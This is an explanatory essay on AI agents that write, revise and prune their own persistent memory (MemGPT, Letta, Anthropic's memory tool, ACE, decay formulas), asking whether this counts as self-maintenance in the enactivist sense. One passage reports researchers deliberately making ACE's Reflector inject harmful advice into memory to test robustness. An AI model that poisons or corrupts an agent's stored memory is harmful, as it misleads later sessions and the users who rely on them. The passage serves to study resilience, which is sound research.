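# AI agents that curate their own memory, and whether this is self-maintenance

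## Agents with a lasting memory and the question they raise

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model selects actions and ordinary software carries them out. Many agents now keep notes that outlast a single run, and in some of them the language model also curates this memory, selecting what to write down, revise and delete. An agent that curates its notes maintains something its later runs depend on, which seems similar to how a living cell keeps going by rebuilding the parts it runs on. A school of thought called enactivism holds that minds grow out of the kind of self-rebuilding that cells do. How similar memory curation is to this process depends partly on engineering details, so those come first.

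### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes the model as a function that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. To write a sentence, the software samples one token from those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again. The probabilities depend on a large set of numbers called the model's parameters or weights. Training adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. After that they normally stay fixed, and a conversation with the model does not change them.

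The weights do store the facts and common sense that a model picked up in training, which *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls implicit memory. But they are poorly suited to storing what an agent learns while working. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that facts in the weights are hard to find or remove, and that adding each new one would require another round of training. So most working agents receive what they have learned as text.

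That text has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. A coding agent's window holds the conversation so far, file contents, command output and any standing instructions. A fact in neither the weights nor the window has no effect on the next token.

The harness is the software around the model. Liu gives the common definition, "agent = model + harness", which makes the harness everything in the agent except the model. In *What makes a harness a harness*, De Macedo (2026) finds this too loose and sets four conditions. A harness must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation; give the model tools for perceiving and changing something outside itself; manage what enters and leaves the context window; and include at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. De Macedo compares it to the straps that connect a draft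 horse's strength to a cart.

Tools work through text as well. A model cannot open a file or run a test itself, so it writes a request in an agreed format, called a tool call. The harness carries out the request and appends the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, gives the example of a user who asks for a fix to failing tests. The model may request a test run, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, edit them and request another run. To say that the model "decided" to edit a file means, at a minimum, that its output contained the edit command and that no fixed rule in the harness dictated it.

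A session is one run of the agent, from the loading of its files to the clearing of its context window. Each new Claude Code session starts with a fresh window, without the conversation from earlier sessions. Even within a session, the model has no memory between calls, so the harness has to supply the accumulated text again each time, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* notes. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* observes that in long sessions even a million-token window fills up. Claude Code then replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may get lost.

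An agent can use what it learned in an earlier session only if something outside the model stored it and something puts it back into the model's context window. Claude Code, for example, saves a transcript of every session on disk, and a user can resume an old session only because the harness reads that file back into the window. Text or data that outlasts a session in this way makes up a memory store.

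Du illustrates the difference with a debugging assistant that works on a large codebase for a week. Without a memory store, it relearns the project's layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. A bigger context window is only a partial substitute. Du reports that on MemoryArena, a benchmark whose later tasks depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones, replacing an agent that actively manages its memory with one that relies on a long context alone cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, makes persistence one of four defining properties of agents, alongside autonomy, pursuit of goals and operation in open environments. The model itself is stateless, so persistence has to come from the system around it.

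### Who looks after the store

Designers have arranged this in several ways, and the differences matter for the comparison with living things.

The simplest arrangement is a log that software keeps and searches. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that writes every event of a session to an append-only log. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. The model can also retrieve part of the log, such as the few events before a particular moment. Anthropic keeps everything because discarding text can be irreversible and it is hard to know which parts later steps will need. The model influences what it reads back but not what the log retains.

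In another arrangement, a separate program tidies the store. Anthropic's *Dreams* documents a job that takes an existing memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions and writes a new store, merging duplicates and replacing stale or contradicted entries with the latest value. The job leaves the old store unchanged, so a developer can inspect the new one and discard it. According to the company's announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can also have the changes take effect automatically. The program is itself a Claude model, which complicates the classification. It counts as separate because it runs as its own job, outside the agent's working session. Someone who identifies the agent with the model alone, rather than with the model plus a particular harness and store, might reasonably say that the agent is tidying its own store.

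In other systems, the working model edits the memory store itself. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives the model a directory of files and commands to view, create, change, rename and delete them. In the documentation's example, a user asks for help with a customer service ticket. The model first lists the directory and finds a file of customer service guidelines and another on refund policies. It opens the guidelines, finds a rule about addressing customers by their first names, and then turns to the reply. If it learns something new, it can write that down for next time. The tool comes with an instruction for the model to record its progress as it goes and to "ASSUME INTERRUPTION", since the context window might reset at any moment and any unrecorded progress would be lost.

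An agent curates its memory in the full sense only when its own decisions determine what it writes, revises, keeps and deletes. Du calls the question of who decides perhaps the most consequential dimension of memory design and the least discussed. Some systems follow fixed rules, such as deleting every record after a set number of days. Some prompt the model to use memory operations as tools, as in MemGPT, an early and influential design. Others train the model on its memory operations, so that it learns which ones help with the task.

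This freedom has limits. With Anthropic's memory tool, the developer's application executes every command, and the developer controls where the files are stored. Anthropic suggests that developers consider capping file sizes and periodically deleting files that haven't been read in a long time. Developers can also tell the model to write only about a given topic. Real products mix these arrangements. Claude Code has saved transcripts, a file of instructions that the user writes, and "auto memory", which Anthropic describes as notes that Claude writes for itself. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to those notes load at the start of every session. Some agents can also edit a self-description file, a stored text about their own character, values or goals.

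### The memory loop in two lines

Du's survey condenses all of this into a pair of equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

The first line describes how the agent acts, and the second describes how its memory changes. The subscript $t$ numbers the steps. The debugging assistant on Monday morning is an example.

- $x_t$ is the input, here a developer's message that the build is failing again.
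- $M_t$ is the memory store as it stands, say forty notes about the project.
- $\mathcal{R}$ is the reading operation. Given the store and the message, it returns the few notes that bear on the problem, among them one from Friday recording that a certain fix crashed the build.
- $g_t$ is the current goal, a working build.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, typically the language model with its weights $\theta$. It turns the message, the retrieved notes and the goal into an action.
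- $a_t$ is that action: the assistant tries a different fix.
- $o_t$ is what comes back from the environment, in this case the output of the tests.
- $r_t$ is any signal of success or failure, such as the number of tests that pass.
- $\mathcal{U}$ is the operation that writes to the store and manages it. It takes the old store and everything that has just happened and produces $M_{t+1}$, the new store, in which Friday's note now also mentions the fix that worked.

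Du stresses that in a well-designed system, $\mathcal{U}$ not only adds entries but also summarizes, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. Actions affect what goes into the store and the store affects later actions, so errors persist. If the assistant blamed the wrong fix in Friday's note, it will avoid a good repair on Monday and may never gather the evidence that would correct the note.

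The arrangements described above are different choices of $\mathcal{U}$. With a pure log, $\mathcal{U}$ only adds a record. With a dream, much of $\mathcal{U}$ runs in a separate job. When the model edits its own store, the edits are among the actions $a_t$, so the policy that produces the agent's behavior also shapes the memory from which it will next act. The weights $\theta$ have no time subscript because neither equation changes them. Under these equations, if the assistant responds differently on Monday than it did on Friday to the same message and goal, the difference comes from $M$ or from chance in the sampling of tokens.

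### Enactivism and the question

Enactivism is a family of views in philosophy and cognitive science that began with *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. Its core claim, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, is that minds arise from the activity by which living creatures create and sustain themselves while dealing with their surroundings. A bacterium must keep exchanging matter and energy with its environment and regulating what crosses its boundary, or it dies. Because it can fail at this, some things are good for it and others bad, without anyone outside setting the standard. Enactivists call such a system autonomous, and Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) name autonomy as the concept that separates enactivism from other views that stress the body's role in thought. The idea comes from the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production,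 which Varela developed with the biologist Humberto Maturana. Later work ties it to closure, an arrangement in which the parts of a system depend on one another for their upkeep. Some branches of enactivism set parts of this account aside. The original version firmly rejects the view of the mind as a processor of information, and its defenders contrast organisms with machines that run on instructions from outside.

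The question is whether an agent that maintains the store on which its continuity depends is maintaining itself, in the enactivist sense. "Continuity" here means that a later session can take up the work and lessons of earlier ones. "Maintains" refers to edits that the agent's own model makes, as in the last of the arrangements above. "Itself" is harder to define, because the agent's own activity changes the store but not the weights, and people and their computers keep the harness running. To answer yes, one would have to show that the store belongs to a set of parts that keep one another going, and that a note can be good or bad for the agent rather than for its user.

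Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language-model agents. *OpenLife* (2026), a paper on artificial life, draws on cybernetics, autopoiesis and enactivism to describe life-like autonomy as acting so as to contribute to one's own continued existence. Whether an agent with a memory store fits this description depends heavily on what "continued existence" means. It could mean that a program keeps running, that a project carries on, or that a character stays recognizable from one session to the next.

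Whether such an agent is conscious is a separate question. Self-maintenance concerns how the parts of a system depend on each other, which an investigator can study by removing a part and watching what happens to the rest, while consciousness concerns whether the system experiences anything. Enactivists do connect the two, and lived experience was a central theme of *The Embodied Mind*. Still, someone can accept that a bacterium maintains itself without deciding whether it feels anything, and someone who thinks the right computation is enough for consciousness could attribute it to an agent that maintained nothing. Software documentation can blur this distinction. The *Background Quickstart Guide* from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, describes an agent as "consciously" saving notes when it uses a memory tool, and memories as "subconsciously" extracted when a background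 process does the work. Those words indicate which process writes the memories and are not evidence of experience.

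## Writing and rewriting memories

Many agents that now edit their own memory follow a design introduced in *MemGPT* (Packer, Fang and colleagues, 2023). Models at the time could read very little text at once. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had a context window of 8,192 tokens, which by the paper's estimate left room for about 140 chat messages.

MemGPT borrows its design from computer operating systems. A computer has a small, fast main memory and a large, slow disk. The operating system moves data between the two, so a program can work with more data than the main memory holds. MemGPT treats the context window as the main memory and a set of databases as the disk. Unlike an ordinary operating system, which moves data by fixed rules, MemGPT lets the language model request many of the moves itself.

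### How MemGPT handles a conversation

Packer and colleagues call everything inside the window the main context. It has three parts:

- The system instructions explain the memory system and its functions to the model, which can't change them.
- The working context is a fixed-size block of text that the model can edit. In a conversation it holds key facts about the user and about the persona the agent has adopted.
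- The message queue holds recent messages, function calls and results. Its first entry is a summary of older messages that no longer fit.

The external context is everything outside the context window, and it has two stores. The software automatically logs every message in recall storage. The model chooses what to put in archival storage, a database for text of any length.

The model manages its memory through function calls, also called tool calls. The paper gives an example of each main operation.

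The model saves information by calling an append function. For example, when a user mentions that it is his birthday and that his mother baked him a chocolate lava cake, the model adds the date and his favorite cake to the working context and then congratulates him.

The model corrects a memory by calling a replace function. In the paper's example, the working context contains the sentence "I watch horror movies." The user says he prefers romantic comedies, and the model sends the old sentence along with a new one to replace it.

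The model retrieves information by searching recall or archival storage. Results arrive a page at a time so that they don't fill the context window. A call can include a flag that makes the software run the model again once the result arrives, so the model can do several searches in a row. Without the flag, the model stops until the next event, such as a user message or a timer.

When the text in the window passes a threshold, for instance 70% of capacity, the software also warns the model that it will soon trim the conversation history and that the model should save anything important. In the paper's example, the model responds by noting that the user enjoys Formula 1 racing and other fast, thrilling activities. When the window is full, the software removes a batch of messages, perhaps half a window's worth, and generates a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. The removed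 messages remain in recall storage, so a model that ignores the warning loses no data, but it will later have to search for information it could have kept in the window.

### The recall results, and why they are history

In the best-known experiment, Packer, Wooders and colleagues tested whether an agent could answer a question about an earlier conversation. They took sets of five chats, each about a dozen messages long, between the same two people and asked about a detail from one of the chats. A language model graded the answers. In the revised version of their paper, they report that GPT-4 alone answered 32.1% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with MemGPT answered 92.5%. For GPT-4 Turbo, a successor with a much larger context window, the scores were 35.3% and 93.4%.

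The comparison favored MemGPT because the plain models got only a summary of the five chats, which left out details, while MemGPT could search the full text. In the first version of the paper, plain GPT-4 scored 63.0% with a summary of all five chats and 79.2% with the last chat in full and a summary of the rest. MemGPT scored 82.4%. At the paper's estimate of 50 tokens per message, all five chats come to about 3,000 tokens, so even GPT-4 could have read them whole, and a current model could read hundreds of such sets at once.

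The experiment is also weak evidence about curation, because the answers were in recall storage, the log that the software writes. A smaller test in the first version is more relevant. Packer and colleagues had the agent start a new conversation and measured how closely its opening line matched known facts about the people in the chats. The agent scored 0.820 with only the working context, which the model always sees. It scored 0.749 with only recall storage, because the model has to choose to search it and seldom did so before starting a conversation.

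MemGPT needed a model that could produce valid function calls. GPT-4 rarely made mistakes with them, while GPT-3.5 and the open Llama 2 models consistently got them wrong. Today's models are trained heavily on tool use, so this problem has mostly gone away.

### From memory blocks to files

The team behind MemGPT later built Letta, a platform for agents with lasting memory. Letta divided the working context into labeled sections called memory blocks. Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* describes each block as having a label, a description of its purpose, a value (the text itself) and a length limit. Two common blocks are "human", for facts about the user, and "persona", for the agent's own character. The documentation's sample persona reads "I am a helpful assistant named Sam. I enjoy helping users solve problems." The software includes these blocks in the prompt every time it calls the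 model. According to Letta's *Base tools*, the model can edit a block by inserting text, replacing a specific passage or "rethinking" the block, which means rewriting it completely. A developer can mark a block as read-only.

In February 2026 Letta rebuilt the memory of its coding agent as a folder of ordinary files. The company reasoned that special memory tools restrict an agent to a few operations, whereas an agent with files can use everything it knows about working on a computer, including writing a script that reorganizes many notes at once. The files are stored in Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. Git records every saved edit, so the previous text can be recovered.

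According to Letta's *MemFS*, all the company's agents now store their memory this way. Files at the top level of the folder, including one named `persona.md`, go into the prompt on every turn. Files in subfolders with their own index stay out of the prompt until the agent opens them. The agent can therefore add a note to every later prompt by moving its file to the top level.

Anthropic's memory tool also uses files, but with a fixed set of six commands. Four of them view, create, delete and rename files. The other two edit text. `insert` adds text after a given line, and `str_replace` replaces one passage with another. The old passage must match the file exactly and occur only once. Otherwise, Anthropic recommends that the application return an error and leave the file unchanged. If the passage occurs several times, the error lists the line numbers so that the model can try again with a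 longer quotation.

The Spring AI Community, which makes tools for Java programmers, also offers a file-based memory with the same six operations. Files are appealing partly because models are already good at using them. For *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), Letta put the conversations from a test called LoCoMo into a file and gave a small model, GPT-4o mini, tools to search it. The agent answered 74.0% of the questions correctly, compared with the 68.5% that Mem0, which sells a specialized memory product, had reported for its best version. Letta has a commercial interest in the result, and it notes that LoCoMo tests retrieval from long conversations. The agent never wrote or revised a memory in this experiment.

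### One fact, stored and then revised

An example shows what an edit does to the store. Anthropic's documentation includes a request to remember that a customer, Acme Corp, prefers email follow-ups. Suppose an agent with the memory tool receives this request on Monday, when its store is one file, `customers.txt`, with a single line about another customer. On Thursday, in a new session, the user mentions that Acme now wants phone calls. The token counts below are estimated at five characters per token, the ratio Packer and colleagues used.

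| Call | `customers.txt` before | `customers.txt` after |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: `insert` after line 1 | (1) Birch Ltd: invoices go to the Leeds office. *9 tokens* | (1) Birch Ltd: invoices go to the Leeds office. (2) Acme Corp: prefers email follow-ups. *16 tokens* |
| Thursday: `view` | (1) Birch Ltd: invoices go to the Leeds office. (2) Acme Corp: prefers email follow-ups. *16 tokens* | No change. *16 tokens* |
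| Thursday: `str_replace`, "prefers email follow-ups" to "prefers phone follow-ups" | (1) Birch Ltd: invoices go to the Leeds office. (2) Acme Corp: prefers email follow-ups. *16 tokens* | (1) Birch Ltd: invoices go to the Leeds office. (2) Acme Corp: prefers phone follow-ups. *16 tokens* |

On Monday the model reads a request of about 12 tokens and writes a 7-token note. When the session ends, the harness clears the window, so Thursday's session starts with no mention of Acme in it. Following the tool's standing instructions, the model first checks its memory directory and opens the file. This adds about 32 tokens to the window: the two lines, their numbers and a header. The store doesn't change. The model can recognize that the user's remark contradicts an earlier note only after it has read the file.

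The revision takes roughly 30 tokens of output, most of them for the command, the file path and the two quoted phrases. The line about Birch is unchanged because the model didn't have to rewrite it. The old preference is no longer in the file. A Git-backed store such as Letta's would still keep the earlier version in its history, but the agent wouldn't see it unless it checked there.

The model could have handled the contradiction differently. If it had inserted a third line about phone calls and left the second alone, the file would have grown to about 23 tokens and contained both preferences without indicating which was current. It could also have written that Acme prefers phone calls and used to prefer email, which takes more space but preserves the history. The tool permits all three edits, and the model's choice determines what it will read in Friday's session.

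### What the notes save

For a single short fact, the memory tool uses more tokens than it saves. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a worked guide from Anthropic, logs the size of the window at every step of several runs with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first call in the runs with the memory tool contained about 900 more tokens than in a run without it, even though the task description was shorter. Most of the difference must come from the tool's description and instructions.

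The balance changes when a note replaces a lot of reading. In one experiment, an agent had eight synthetic review articles about animals and other organisms used in aging research, each about 41,000 tokens long. In the first session, it read four of them and saved its findings in a file of about 3,000 tokens. A follow-up task covered all eight organisms and ran twice, once with that file in the memory directory and once with the directory empty.

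| Second session | Articles read | Largest window |
|---|---|---|
| Empty memory directory | 8 | 333,977 tokens |
| Notes from the first session | 4 | 172,623 tokens |

The agent with notes opened the file, read only the four articles it didn't cover, and used `str_replace` to add what it had learned. A 3,000-token note took the place of about 165,000 tokens of source text. He compared token counts and the number of articles read in one run with the notes and one without, but did not grade the two final texts. He also warns that the benefit depends on the agent's judgment about what to write. If the first session had left sparse notes, the second would have had to go back to the articles.

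There is less evidence on how well agents do this work. When it launched the memory tool in September 2025, Anthropic reported in *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* that combining the tool with context editing, which automatically clears old tool results from the window, improved performance on an internal test of complex searches by 39%. Context editing alone improved performance by 29%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the agent's notes. Outside researchers have also started to examine such tools. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark that controls how much context an agent accumulates, compares memory tools with other strategies. Its developers had to build their own versions of the tools because the companies behind the leading models haven't released theirs.

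### When a rewrite destroys the memory

In the Acme example, the model changed one word and the software left the rest of the file alone. Some systems instead have the model write out its entire memory again at every update, so anything it fails to reproduce is lost.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which a model keeps a single document of strategies and code snippets and rewrites it after each task. The researchers ran it on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday errands in simulated apps such as email, payments and music. The document grew over the course of 60 updates, and then a single rewrite reduced it to about a paragraph.

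| State of the memory | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 tokens | 63.7% |
| After step 60 | 18,282 tokens | 66.7% |
| After step 61 | 122 tokens | 57.1% |

Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. The rewrite removed more than 99% of the text, and the agent then did worse than it would have done with no memory. They attribute the collapse to models' tendency to compress a long text when asked to rewrite it in full. To keep all 18,282 tokens, the model would have had to output them again at every step, with its changes included.

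This was a case study of one sequence of updates, and collapse isn't the usual outcome. Across all of AppWorld, Dynamic Cheatsheet raised the average score from 42.4 to 51.9 with the same underlying model, DeepSeek-V3.1. But each version of the document replaces the one before, so one bad rewrite can lose everything. Letta's "rethink" operation carries the same risk, as does Anthropic's `create` command if the developer lets it overwrite existing files. Version history makes such a loss reversible if someone notices it.

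As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose storing the memory as a list of small, separate entries. Their system, ACE, gives one model three roles. The Generator attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it. The Reflector studies the attempt and extracts lessons. The Curator turns those lessons into a few new entries. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, which record how many times it proved helpful and how many times it proved harmful. Ordinary code, not a language model, then adds the new entries to the list, updates the counters and merges entries that are close in meaning. Because the model never rewrites the whole list, it can't accidentally erase it.

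The researchers ran ACE with and without the itemized updates. On AppWorld's standard test set, the agent averaged 53.3 with no memory, 56.9 when ACE rewrote the memory in full and 70.3 when it made itemized edits, so most of the gain from memory came from making itemized edits. The pattern held for other models. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the average was 54.2 without memory, 58.9 with Dynamic Cheatsheet and 65.8 with ACE. With the smaller GPT-OSS-120B, Dynamic Cheatsheet slightly lowered the average over the whole benchmark, from 34.6 to 33.1, while ACE raised it to 42.2. Small edits are also faster and cheaper. ACE processed a set of financial questions in about an hour and a half for $2.90, while Dynamic Cheatsheet took 18 hours and cost $17.70.

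ACE achieves this partly by giving the model less control. The model still writes the entries and judges whether they helped, but software determines how they are added to the list and which near-duplicates are merged. A system that leaves every edit to the model comes closer to full curation but, on this evidence, is also more likely to damage its memory.

Itemized edits protect good entries from deletion, but they don't ensure that the entries are true. Zhang and colleagues tested this on FiNER, a task of labeling figures in financial documents. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 70.7% right without a memory. When ACE updated its memory during the test and had the correct answer after each question, accuracy rose to 76.7%. Without the correct answers, accuracy was 67.3%, lower than with no memory, because misleading lessons had accumulated in the list. In a separate experiment, the researchers instructed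 the Reflector to produce harmful advice. Accuracy dropped to 66.7% when it did so at every step but still reached 76.1% when it did so at every fifth step, so the memory could tolerate a fair number of bad entries.

A false entry can be hard to catch later. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of design patterns, notes that a mistaken conclusion can survive after the material it was based on has left the context window. In the Acme example, Thursday's session has Monday's note but not the conversation it came from. If the model had mistakenly written "Birch" instead of "Acme", nothing in the file would have revealed the mistake.

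### From output back to input

The model generated the tokens in Monday's note, and the application saved them. On Thursday the application put them back in the context window, where they affected the probabilities of the next tokens just as a user's message would. Letta describes the window as "compiled" from its stored memory blocks each time the software calls the model, so a sentence that the model writes into its persona block is part of the input to every later call until something changes it.

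In He's two runs, the only difference in starting conditions was the file from the first session, and it changed which articles the agent chose to read. The agent then revised the file, so a third session would start from text that two earlier sessions had shaped. When the model can also choose which files load automatically, as in Letta's current design, its output affects both the content of its notes and which notes it sees again.

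A developer can break this loop at any point by making a block read-only or by giving the next session an empty directory, as He did for the comparison.

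## Keeping and discarding memories

Disk space is cheap, so an agent could keep every note it wrote, but room in the context window is scarcer. Each note the harness loads leaves less space for the task, and models recall material from the middle of a long window less reliably than material at either end, as Du notes. An agent with a large store therefore has to search it and load only a few entries, and the search gets harder as the store grows.

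*Selective Forgetting* (Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi, 2026) gives some idea of how much harder it is to answer questions from a larger memory. The researchers built a system that turns conversations into a graph, with nodes for people, places, events or preferences and edges for the relations between them. They tested it on LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. When each question had its own graph, the system answered 45.4% correctly, as graded by a language model. When all 500 histories went into one graph of 27,021 nodes, it answered 30.0% correctly. Part of the drop must come from mixing unrelated conversations, which an agent with a single user would face less often.

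Old entries cause trouble even in a small store. *PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated note can match a question as closely as the current one, so searches will keep returning it. Often nothing in the conversation marks the old note as wrong. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark invalidates a memory without explicitly contradicting it. For example, someone whose notes list a favorite gym in Leeds might mention a move to Madrid. Models often accepted questions that assumed the old situation still held.

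Outright contradictions are easier to spot but not always easier to resolve, because the newer statement may be false. If the user types "Leicester" by mistake, an agent that always keeps the latest value will overwrite a correct note.

### Letting entries fade

The crudest way to prune memory is to limit its size. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that drop material by age alone, oldest first, whenever the memory passes a set length.

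Other systems let entries fade unless the agent uses them. *MemoryBank* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea from Hermann Ebbinghaus, a nineteenth-century psychologist who measured how quickly people forget. In its companion chatbot, an entry's retention falls exponentially with the time since its last recall. Each recall resets that time to zero and makes the entry fade more slowly afterwards.

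Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, use a more detailed version. Every stored fact has a weight $w$, which starts at 1 and falls as the conversation goes on:

$$w = e^{-\lambda \Delta t}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_0\, e^{-0.15k}$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the number of conversation turns since the system last retrieved the fact, and $k$ is the number of times the system has retrieved it. The base rate $\lambda_0$ is 0.05 for ordinary facts, 0.69 for passing states (which fade within four turns), and 0 for facts about who the user is (which never fade). When the weight falls below 0.1, the software removes the fact from the working store.

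Suppose we applied this rule to the customer file from the earlier example and treated both notes as ordinary facts. The agent has never retrieved the note about Birch's invoices but has retrieved the note about Acme's phone calls ten times.

| | Birch note (k = 0) | Acme note (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate per turn | 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.223 = 0.0112 |
| Weight after 40 turns | 0.135 | 0.640 |
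| Weight after 100 turns | 0.007 | 0.328 |
| Turns until removal | 46 | 206 |

The weight reaches the 0.1 threshold when $\lambda \Delta t$ equals the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.30. Dividing 2.30 by each rate gives the two lifetimes in the last row.

The formula doesn't measure whether a note is true or how much harm losing it would do. If Birch gets one invoice a quarter, its note could disappear between invoices. In Edogun and colleagues' system this would do little harm, because a removed fact moves to an archive that the software also searches for every question. Their results are therefore little help in judging the effects of real deletion. When they also tried using the weights to rank search results, the share of answers the search found fell by 5.3 percentage points.

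Other studies also offer little evidence that fading makes agents more accurate. Zhong and colleagues recommended it mainly because forgetting makes a companion seem more natural. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) adopts their rule and deletes entries below a threshold, but its tests didn't simulate the passage of time, so the rule never affected the scores.

A designer chooses the curve and the threshold, while the counts come from the agent's own activity. Every search strengthens the memories it returns, so reading the store changes it. Edogun and colleagues had to open their store in read-only mode for testing, because otherwise the first 899 questions would have altered the store used to answer question 900.

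### Scoring importance

Frequent use is a rough guide to an entry's value, and some designers also use other criteria. *FadeMem* (2026) adjusts each entry's rate of decay to its importance and also removes entries that have gone unused for too long. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) computes an entry's strength from how often the agent has used it, how important it is, how many times later information has confirmed it and how emotionally charged it is. The formula takes the logarithm of the number of uses, so the tenth use adds much less than the first.

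Rusu and colleagues apply a score to their graph. Every 400 turns, their forgetting module computes for each node

$$\text{score} = 0.35\,\text{recency} + 0.25\,\text{frequency} + 0.20\,\text{centrality} + 0.20\,\text{newness}$$

and removes all nodes below 0.10, along with their edges. Recency depends on the last time the system used the node and halves every 90 days. Newness depends on when the node entered the graph and halves every 1,000 turns. Centrality grows with the number of edges, which protects a node that connects many others, such as a close relative who comes up in many stories.

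The researchers ran the module once on the merged graph. It removed 9.8% of the nodes and cut the file from 440.6 to 398.6 megabytes. Word overlap with the correct answers didn't change, and the share of answers judged correct fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So the agent could lose a tenth of its memory with little or no loss in answer quality. It's unclear whether the score chose nodes better than random selection would, because the researchers didn't compare it with removing a tenth of the nodes at random. They name that test as their first priority for further work.

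All these methods use a formula to decide which memories to keep. The alternative is to let the model choose. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Mem0, in which a language model compares new information with existing entries and issues commands to update or delete them. A model can also issue such commands with Anthropic's memory tool. A model can use information that no decay formula contains, such as whether a customer has closed its account. But its choices are only as good as its judgment, which some developers train with rewards.

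### Compaction, and whose act it is

Pruning also happens inside the context window, when software replaces older conversation with a summary, as in Claude Code and MemGPT. Developers call this compaction. It affects the memory store only indirectly, because an agent can save only what is still in its window.

In *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (2026), a guest post on the mathematics and physics blog *The n-Category Café*, the computer scientist William Waites describes a compaction system he built. A second program, the compressor, tracks how many tokens the agent uses. When the count passes a threshold, such as 150,000, the compressor pauses the agent, copies the contents of its context window, has a language model summarize them, loads the summary and lets the agent resume. The agent receives no information about this process.

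To test the system, Waites set the threshold to zero so that a single message would trigger compaction. The compressor turned 3,404 tokens into 541. Waites then asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction. The agent correctly explained what compaction is but said none had happened yet. It also confirmed that its context window contained a summary and described it accurately. When asked how the summary got there, it said the system had provided a briefing at the start of the conversation.

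This is one conversation with one agent, but the error is easy to explain because the window contained the summary and no trace of the text it replaced. When Waites added a line to the window with the number of compactions so far, the same model answered correctly.

The agent did not curate its memory in this case, because the model never issued a command to discard the text. A fixed threshold started the process, and a separate model call chose which words to keep. Someone who counts the harness as part of the agent could object that the compressor is part of it too, and that a body also clears away waste without anyone deciding that it should. That fairly describes the whole system, but it means that anything a developer programs the harness to do, such as emptying the store every Friday, would also count as the agent's own act.

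The added line lets the agent report its history correctly and treat the summary with caution, but still gives it no control over what the summary omits. Another of Waites's additions gives it some control by letting it "pin" a document, which the compressor must then carry over word for word. Similarly, MemGPT warns the model before trimming a conversation, so the model can save something first. In both designs, software still forces the cut, but the model's output affects what is kept.

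Each new summary condenses the last one, so what the agent keeps matters more with every round. Du calls the resulting loss of information summarization drift. In Du's example, a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly survives one summary but is gone by the third.

Summaries hurt performance in a memory store too. Zhou and colleagues tested the LightMem system with different ways of storing a user's messages and scored its answers by word overlap with the correct ones. On LoCoMo, the test of long conversations that Letta also used, LightMem scored 38.9 with the original messages and 15.6 with summaries. Removing only filler words barely lowered the LoCoMo score, to 38.6, but on LongMemEval it reduced the share of answers containing the exact correct phrase from 26.0% to 10.7%.

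How much an agent loses by storing a shorter version of a conversation depends on the question it later has to answer. Edogun and colleagues compared a store of extracted facts with a search of the full transcript. The extracted facts scored 25.5 points higher on questions about time, because the system had converted phrases like "two weekends ago" into dates when it stored them. The transcript search scored 14.6 points higher on a set of questions whose answers were often long paraphrases of what someone had said. For example, when a speaker called a novel gripping, the stored fact recorded that the speaker had read it but left out "gripping".

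### Repeating stored mistakes

Keeping everything has its own drawback. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured it in three agents. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. Each stores past tasks with its own solutions and retrieves the most similar ones as examples for each new task.

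The researchers varied which records were stored and which were deleted. In some runs a language model judged which solutions were good enough to keep. In others the researchers compared each solution with the correct answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. They also tested a rule that deletes a record after several uses if the tasks it served as an example for went badly on average. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

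| What the agent keeps | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting examples only | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| What a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, with deletion judged by the model | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| What matches the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, with deletion judged by the correct answer | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

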